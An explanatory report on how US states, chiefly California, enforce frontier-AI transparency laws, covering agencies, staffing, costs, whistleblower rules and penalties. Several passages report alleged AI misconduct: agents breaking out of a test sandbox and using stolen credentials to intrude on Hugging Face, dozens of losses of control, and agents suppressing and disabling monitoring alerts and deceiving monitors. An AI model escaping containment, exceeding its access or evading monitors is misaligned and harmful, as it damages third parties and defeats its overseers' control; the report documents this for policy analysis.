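# State AI safety commissions: staffing, costs and power to enforce transparency rules on frontier developers

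## What a state AI agency would do and which rules it would enforce

State AI safety laws in the United States require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies' duties are much the same in all three states, but each state has chosen a different enforcer, and in 2026 California's legislature debated whether the work needs a dedicated body. The practical question behind that debate is who in state government would notice if a company departed from its framework, and what they could do about it.

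A case of this kind came up within weeks of the California law taking effect. According to Fortune (2026), a private watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards guard against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. The dispute is about how to interpret wording that OpenAI wrote itself. To settle it, an official would have to read the framework closely, find out which safeguards the company applied, and have the power to demand the records.

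### What a transparency rule requires

Which companies the rules cover depends on two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, and the New York text published by the New York State Senate both define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training run. A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

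Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models fall outside these definitions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital that runs a chatbot on a rented model therefore has no duties under these rules. A start-up that completes one enormous training run but has little revenue counts as a frontier developer, with the lighter set of duties. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

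"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

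The main duties in California and New York come to four, and the two states share nearly all of the wording.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Publish the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use | Summarize the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
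| Incident reports | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Send the state regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
| No false statements | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk or its management | Do not mislead about compliance with the framework |

None of these duties requires a model to be safe. A safety rule would keep a model off the market until it met a set standard. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to create an AI standards commission, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for such a rule. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk. If a model fails, he wants its release blocked or reversed, much as aviation regulators treat aircraft.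 Under a transparency rule, the company picks its own thresholds, and the state can object only when the company hides, misstates or breaks them. The law firm Latham & Watkins makes a similar distinction, saying that SB 53 relies on policymaking and reporting and imposes no downstream liability on developers.

A company may loosen its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, cites an index by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Neither statute forbids a company from doing that openly.

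The duty to follow one's own framework blurs the distinction somewhat. It makes a voluntary promise enforceable by the state, so an enforcer has to judge a company's conduct as well as check that a document exists. It also gives companies a reason to make few promises or vague ones. California may move further towards safety rules. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for legislation that would include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

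### The five jobs of an enforcer

Enforcement consists of five jobs: setting standards, receiving filings, checking them, investigating violations and punishing them. One body could do all five, but California and New York both divide them among different bodies.

**Setting standards** means deciding what counts as an adequate framework, a sound test or a competent audit. The statutes leave most of this open. Both list ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but neither sets a minimum for any. A body with rulemaking power can fill some of these gaps by issuing binding regulations. New York gave that power to a new office, which may also add reporting and publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power. It may let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by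 following an equivalent federal standard.

**Receiving filings** is important because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Journalists and watchdog groups therefore cannot read these reports on the state's behalf, as they can with published frameworks. The public will see only anonymized annual summaries, from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York.

The incident reports an agency receives also depend on how the statute defines a critical safety incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the models broke out of their isolated environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI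 to tell the state, partly because the law "expressly excludes" evaluations of this kind.

The statute is narrower than that. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, none of which KQED's account of the hack mentions. The other is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute makes an exception for evaluations only in this last case, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". Whether a test of hacking skill fits that description is debatable, and someone in state government would have to decide.

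**Checking** means comparing what a company has filed or published with what it did. Both statutes require an office to review incident reports, but neither requires one to check whether a company followed its published framework, which is what was needed in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. To fill that gap, New York plans to have a new research center at Binghamton University help it review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers (2026). Employees can also give the state information. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks who tell the attorney general about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk.

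**Investigating** means seeking information that companies have not published, which takes legal power to compel answers. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the Hugging Face hack and other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). During the inquiry, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's later court complaint, as reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026). These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. A subpoena does not guarantee full answers, and in mid-November Bonta's office said that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions (Los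 Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

**Punishing** developers falls mainly to the courts. In both states the attorney general must sue to collect the main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum starts at $1 million per violation. An attorney general can also sue under older laws that apply to every business. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's own penalty section provides only for fines. OpenAI says the suit singles it out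 for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

### Four ways to organize the work

The first option is an independent commission, which has its own members, usually on fixed terms, and a mandate limited to AI. Such a commission can set standards without having any role in enforcement. California's SB 813, as it stood before the Assembly committee in July 2026, would have created one with seven members on four-year terms, drawn from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labor and accountancy, plus the attorney general. The commission would have set standards for auditors of AI systems. It would not have fined anyone, and failing to meet one of its standards would not by itself have made a company liable.

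New York put its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside an existing regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services. A section of state law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires large frontier developers to register with DIGIT and pay a levy that covers the cost of overseeing them. Such an office can use its parent department's lawyers, payroll and procedures from the first day, but it has to compete with the department's other work for attention.

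A state can also leave enforcement to the attorney general alone. California comes close to this, since its Office of Emergency Services receives reports but cannot sue over them. The attorney general already has investigators and litigators, but they cover every industry, and few will know how to read a model evaluation. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, report that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to provide some of the missing expertise.

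In the remaining arrangement, private auditors check the developers and the state oversees the auditors. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside firms every year to audit their compliance. Under SB 813, the state would go further by designating the most capable auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), qualified to assess whether an AI system goes well beyond the legal minimum. An obvious worry is that there may be too few auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, as the same Assembly committee explained in its analysis *SB 53*. The final law dropped the audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, predicted in February 2026 that they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast in *Author of California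 AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### The case for and against a dedicated agency

Supporters of a dedicated agency, meaning a state body created mainly to set AI standards or enforce AI laws, argue first that it would build expertise. Staff who read every framework and incident report would learn what normal practice looks like and could spot an evasive clause before anyone litigates over it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group whose letter the Assembly committee quotes, adds that technical requirements in a statute can go out of date before they take effect, whereas a standing body can keep revising its standards. An agency would also monitor companies between scandals, when an attorney general has other cases to run, and would give companies, employees and victims one place to report. At present, officials can end up learning about incidents from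 the press. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, their letter cited press articles and the victim's technical report.

Opponents object first to the cost of a new agency and the difficulty of staffing it. The agency must either draw on the state's General Fund, the main pot of tax money, where it competes with schools and health care, or charge the industry a levy. It must also compete with AI companies for a small pool of specialists. The California Chamber of Commerce argued against SB 813 that no seven commissioners could master every field in which people use AI, and that established standards organizations convene thousands of experts to do this work. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned of duplication with audit rules in other California bills and with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. The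 agency could also come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture; the July version of SB 813 reserved two of the seven seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. Finally, the work may be wasted if Congress passes a law that displaces the state's. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes New York's statute as already in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

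## California's SB 53: enforcement by existing agencies

California divided the work of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, among three existing offices instead of creating a new agency. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. The Department of Technology advises the legislature on which companies the law should cover. The attorney general, who runs the California Department of Justice, receives whistleblower reports and is the only official who can sue for the law's penalties. The state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

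### The expert report and the late amendments

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have created a state board for frontier models. Newsom then convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to propose another approach, and the group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for members before a floor vote, gives the clearest account of how the legislature used that report. The analysis exists in two versions, and the earlier one appears to describe the bill before the amendments of 5 September 2025.

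The working group followed the principle of "trust but verify" and wanted companies to disclose their models' risks, what they do about them and how the two relate. It also wanted companies to publish the results of pre-release tests, including tests by outsiders. It argued that a state gathers the most evidence by requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them too. It suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct even if the conduct is legal, since it may still violate company policy. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, matched the bill to the working group's report in a letter that the earlier analysis quotes.

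SB 53 included all of this in some form, but the September amendments removed much of the verification. According to the later version of the California Legislature's analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the yearly outside audits. They narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Companies would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, but now they give the state only a confidential summary.

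The same amendments raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected, noting that the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. They argued that a small firm can build a powerful model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Frontier developers below the threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but SB 53's penalty section does not apply to them.

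### Which office handles which duty

The text of SB 53 in the AGORA database sends companies' documents to several different places.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Company website |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before release | Company website |
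| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
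| Notice of whistleblower rights | All frontier developers | Yearly, or on permanent display | Covered employees |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported | Company officers and directors, every quarter |

A company must post its safety framework online but does not have to send it to any state office. It may redact passages in its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

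The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer files, and may review reports filed by members of the public. It can forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, such as the attorney general's office. SB 53 gives the office no power to question a company, inspect its records or fine it. If a report lacks detail, the office can ask for more, but SB 53 does not require the company to answer.

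The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents that put someone's life or physical safety in imminent danger. The trade groups complained that even 15 days was too rigid because a company may not have all the facts by then, but the law lets a developer amend its report later.

The Department of Technology has the smallest role. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. The department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that caused trouble in 2026.

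### Whistleblowers

Since no office has to compare a company's conduct with its framework, employees are an important source of information about violations. The ban on retaliation protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and they need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these disclosures.

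An employee who sues under the whistleblower protection must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

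The September amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Engineers outside the safety teams aren't covered either, so one who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law is tied to illegal conduct, as the trade groups themselves noted, while the working group was worried about conduct that is dangerous without being illegal. The trade groups still thought the general law was enough for everyone and that special rules for one industry would cause confusion.

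### Staff and money

SB 53 imposes no levy on developers, so the General Fund has to pay for enforcement. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose figures appear in the later analysis, could give only rough estimates of the cost.

| Office | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Receive and review filings, write yearly summaries | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus one-time computer costs |
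| Department of Technology | Yearly advice on definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| Department of Justice | Lawsuits, yearly summary of whistleblower reports | Unknown; at least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff |
| Government Operations Agency | Plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | $2.5 million in total, by the agency's own estimate |

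The CalCompute plan is a separate project inside the same law, and its section takes effect only if the legislature provides money for it.

The Department of Justice had earlier given a much firmer figure. In the earlier version of the California Legislature's analysis, the department would receive and review incident reports as well as sue. It expected this work to cost $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year afterwards, for outside consultants and eight posts: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. It said it could not absorb the cost and would need an appropriation. The final law moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which had no comparable background in AI, and the department's costs now depend on how often it sues.

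These are forecasts from September 2025, not budgets, but the OpenAI case gives an idea of the scale. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's suit in November 2026, lists eight of the department's lawyers on its first page, not counting Attorney General Rob Bonta. The department had once wanted eight people, including support staff, for all its work under SB 53, though these lawyers presumably have other cases as well.

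California can afford a few million dollars to enforce SB 53. AI companies and related businesses brought $366 billion of venture capital into the state in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Budget projections suggest that this investment helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Each office must still secure its funding in the state budget, and a surplus that depends heavily on two companies could shrink quickly.

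### Were the 2026 break-ins reportable?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorized access to, alteration of, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit deception.

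The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case for testing this. Bonta alleges in the complaint that it lasted about two and a half days, and some 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June and, in another incident, gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

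Bonta uses the term "loss of control" for the more than 80 cases that OpenAI disclosed to his office, and most people would describe these events the same way. The published allegations concern intrusions into computers and data, not injuries, so on those facts a company could have 80 such cases without having to report any of them under this heading.

It is harder to tell whether the Hugging Face attack counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. It fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the definition also sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On the natural reading, such a risk materializes when damage of that size occurs. One could argue for a broader reading that covers the Hugging Face attack, in which any harm from an autonomous cyberattack is enough if the attack might have gone much further.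 But that would leave the $1 billion figure with very little effect, and legislators had just narrowed the incident categories.

The state's best argument would be deception. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI. Using stolen credentials on Hugging Face's servers deceives Hugging Face, while the statute concerns deception of the developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Even if that happened in this attack, the state would still have to show that a test of hacking skill falls outside the exception for evaluations. An attack by hundreds of coordinated agents on an outside company would probably be good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

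So the Hugging Face attack was probably not reportable, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. Whether the Anthropic and Meta break-ins were reportable also depends on whether anyone was hurt and whether the model deceived its own developer outside a test for deception. In early October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This is a stronger candidate for reporting, because the exception for evaluations would not apply if an agent actually did this deceptively during ordinary work.

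Even under a wider definition, the 15-day reporting period would start only when a company discovers an incident, so a company with weak monitoring would have fewer incidents to report. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards. KPBS reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

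The state might still get some information from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of running such agents inside the company, it had to send a summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, but it did not have to describe any particular break-in there.

### What the state has enforced so far

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public. Outsiders also cannot yet tell how many reports came in during the law's first year, because the first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027.

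Attorney General Bonta has mainly used powers older than SB 53. In August 2026, he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena and the lawsuit against OpenAI followed. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

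The allegations still resemble conduct that SB 53 prohibits. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. The Unfair Competition Law is broader because it covers misleading promises about security even when they don't concern catastrophic risk. It also covers "unlawful" business practices, so a lawyer could try to base a claim under it on a breach of SB 53.

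The remedies differ more than the accusations. The state wants court-ordered changes, surrender of profits, and repayment of money or property gained through unfair competition, none of which SB 53's penalty section offers. It is also seeking smaller fines per violation than SB 53 allows, at $2,500 for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. Counting each misleading statement or each misled customer could produce a far larger sum. No court had ruled on any of this when IBTimes UK reported on the case in November.

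### One violation, step by step

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has promised in its safety framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. With a rival about to release a competing product, the developer skips the test and releases its model on schedule.

A company that skips a test promised in its framework must still publish a report on the day it releases the model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what other steps the company took under the framework. An accurate report would reveal the skipped test, while a false statement would be a second violation unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The company will probably publish a vague report, with a sentence such as "we consulted external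 experts" that could describe a two-hour call. It could also say that it had already changed its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so outsiders may be comparing its conduct with an outdated text for up to a month.

The Office of Emergency Services would probably not be told about a skipped test, because it is not a critical safety incident and the quarterly summaries concern models that a company uses internally. The state would more likely learn of it from a watchdog group that compared the two published documents, from a journalist, or from someone on the company's safety team who wrote to the attorney general, and only the safety team member would know for certain that the test never took place.

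The attorney general could then open an investigation and subpoena the test plans, the contract with the outside experts and the emails about the release date. SB 53 itself adds no right to inspect a company's offices or models, but it helps a little with evidence by requiring the developer to keep an unredacted copy of whatever it published. Getting answers may be slow. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI's response to his subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

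If the evidence supports a violation, the attorney general files a civil suit. No one else, including watchdog groups, customers and the Office of Emergency Services, can sue for the penalty. The company would argue about the wording of its own promise, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Such arguments could concern what counts as an outside expert or which models are "new". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million.

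That maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of the developer's annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. The original cap of $10 million would have equaled less than four and a half hours of revenue. Penalties for several violations can add up, and SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, but it would take 200 maximum penalties to reach 1% of annual revenue. Skipping the test would be profitable if the release brought in even one extra day of sales.

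The trade groups, by contrast, called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. That is a fair objection for a missing field in a form, but the law already ties the fine to the severity of the violation. The $1 million cap therefore matters only for serious violations, where it limits how much the company can be fined.

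### Whether publicity deters more than the fine

One reply to this arithmetic is that the fine hardly matters, because a developer that breaks its commitments also faces bad press, lawsuits and customer mistrust, which may cost it more than $1 million. Anthropic made a related argument when it supported SB 53. It wrote that companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and a common legal duty would ease some of that pressure.

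Litigation risk is the best-supported part of the reply. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. Other attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, have also demanded information about the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). An order to change how a company tests its models, or to hand over profits, could easily cost more than any SB 53 penalty. Plaintiffs can also use a company's published framework against it as a written promise. OpenAI says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports, so public attention and legal pressure together seem to have some effect.

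But these pressures followed an attack on another company, which had good reason to speak up, while the skipped test in the example has no victim to report it. Publicity can only pressure a company over what the public learns, and KPBS reported that OpenAI told Bonta's office about more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from being candid, since the state based its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

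Reputation is an even weaker incentive when competitors have the same problem. The admissions from Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's reply to the suit that other labs face the same challenge. A customer who leaves OpenAI over a break-in will find few leading developers that haven't had one.

Publicity and lawsuits probably deter violations more than the fine does, but a $1 million fine is a weak deterrent for a company of this size, so they could still have little effect. They also depend on someone discovering the violation, and SB 53 doesn't assign that job to any office. No public case so far shows a developer keeping to its framework, or abandoning it, because of what SB 53 might cost it.

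### The executive order of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an order that tries to close some of these gaps, two years after vetoing tougher rules, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives all three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency:

- **By 16 November 2026**, recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts.
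- **By 1 May 2027**, publish the criteria and procedures by which independent verification organizations (IVOs) can apply for state designation under SB 813, which Newsom had signed earlier that month.
- **By 1 December 2027**, complete the preparations that another section of state law requires and begin the work that follows. This appears to be the registry of AI auditors created by a separate law, AB 1405.

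The recommendations had to cover at least four ideas: placing IVOs inside large developers' labs for periodic audits, independently verifying frameworks and risk assessments, requiring a way to shut down a frontier model, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the order, the wider definition would cover "recently reported incidents" of lost control. The announcement gave the Hugging Face attack as the example, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. This suggests that the governor's office also doubted whether the existing definition covered the attack.

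The order provides no money or positions. It assigns no tasks to the Department of Technology or the attorney general, and requires only that the Office of Emergency Services be consulted. The duties under SB 53 stay the same, since an executive order cannot change them.

The agency met its first deadline with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, according to UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Several of the report's proposals would reverse the compromises of September 2025. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed IVOs would test models against them and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that whistleblower protection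 would extend to contractors and former employees.

Under the report's proposal, state officials could also halt a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. After every shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance. This work would be much more technical than the office's job under SB 53, which is mainly to read and summarize reports.

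These proposals bind no one until the legislature passes them. On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. If they miss Newsom's deadline, the decision passes to his successor, Xavier Becerra. The only new funding CalMatters describes in the proposals is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, and it would go to CalCompute rather than to the offices that enforce SB 53.

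## Two California proposals for a regulator with binding powers

Before the break-ins of 2026, Californians had proposed two regulators with more power than any of the offices that enforce SB 53. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the final say over the state's AI safety regulations. A ballot initiative from December 2025 would have created a California AI Safety Commission that could delay a company's next model, issue emergency orders and impose fines itself. The initiative's author withdrew it in February 2026. State fiscal officials estimated what the commission would cost, and its funding plan is detailed enough to check.

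### The board and the division in SB 1047

Legislators redesigned the proposed regulator several times in 2024. The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. By June, the bill placed the division in the Government Operations Agency instead, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The July draft put it under a five-member board.

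The division would have done most of the daily work. The July draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047* would have required developers to report safety incidents to it within 72 hours and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The division would have reviewed the certifications every year, published summaries of them and released anonymized incident reports. It would have written standards for preventing "critical harms", the bill's term for the disasters it was meant to prevent, and updated by regulation the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. Its other duties would have included drafting model jury instructions and advising on which AI events might justify a state of emergency. It could not have sued anyone, but it would have reported possible violations to the attorney general.

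Developers would have paid for all this. The division could have charged them fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a separate Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the division could have spent only after the legislature appropriated the money.

In August 2024, legislators removed the division, its fees and its fund from the bill, according to the bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). They directed incident reports to the attorney general instead and replaced the perjury certification with a signed statement of compliance. They kept the board and expanded it to nine members.

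Under the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill, since senior staff at AI companies usually own shares in them. Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor who disliked a vote could have replaced up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation of the replacements.

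The board would have had binding power over rules, but no power to question a company or stop a release. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have issued yearly regulations on the computing thresholds and on how auditors must work, along with guidance on preventing critical harms. The board would have had to approve the regulations and guidance before they took effect.

The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could ask a court for an injunction against any violation. The heaviest fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, those fines would be $10 million and $30 million. But they applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer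 that skipped a promised test without causing such harm or an imminent threat would not have owed these fines, whereas under SB 53 it can owe up to $1 million.

After the August amendments, the bill's section on the board contained no fee or levy. The board would have had to rely on the state budget, and any fines would have gone to a fund for the attorney general's law enforcement work.

Fiscal staff estimated the cost of SB 1047, but what is known of their estimate is little help in working out the board's cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee listed "increased incarceration costs" among the leading expenses, according to Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a newsletter post critical of the bill. Those costs presumably came from the perjury provision, which legislators later removed. A later bill, SB 69, is a better guide to the cost of the attorney general's share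 of the work. It would have built up AI expertise in the California Department of Justice. The department expected that to cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year afterwards, for 28 staff and outside consultants, according to a California Legislature analysis.

### What the veto message objected to

In the central passage of his veto message, which the California Legislature quoted in its analysis of SB 53, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable." He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and added that any framework has to keep pace with the technology. The passage doesn't mention the board, its members or its cost, and it doesn't support the claim, sometimes made, that the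 veto rejected a state AI agency.

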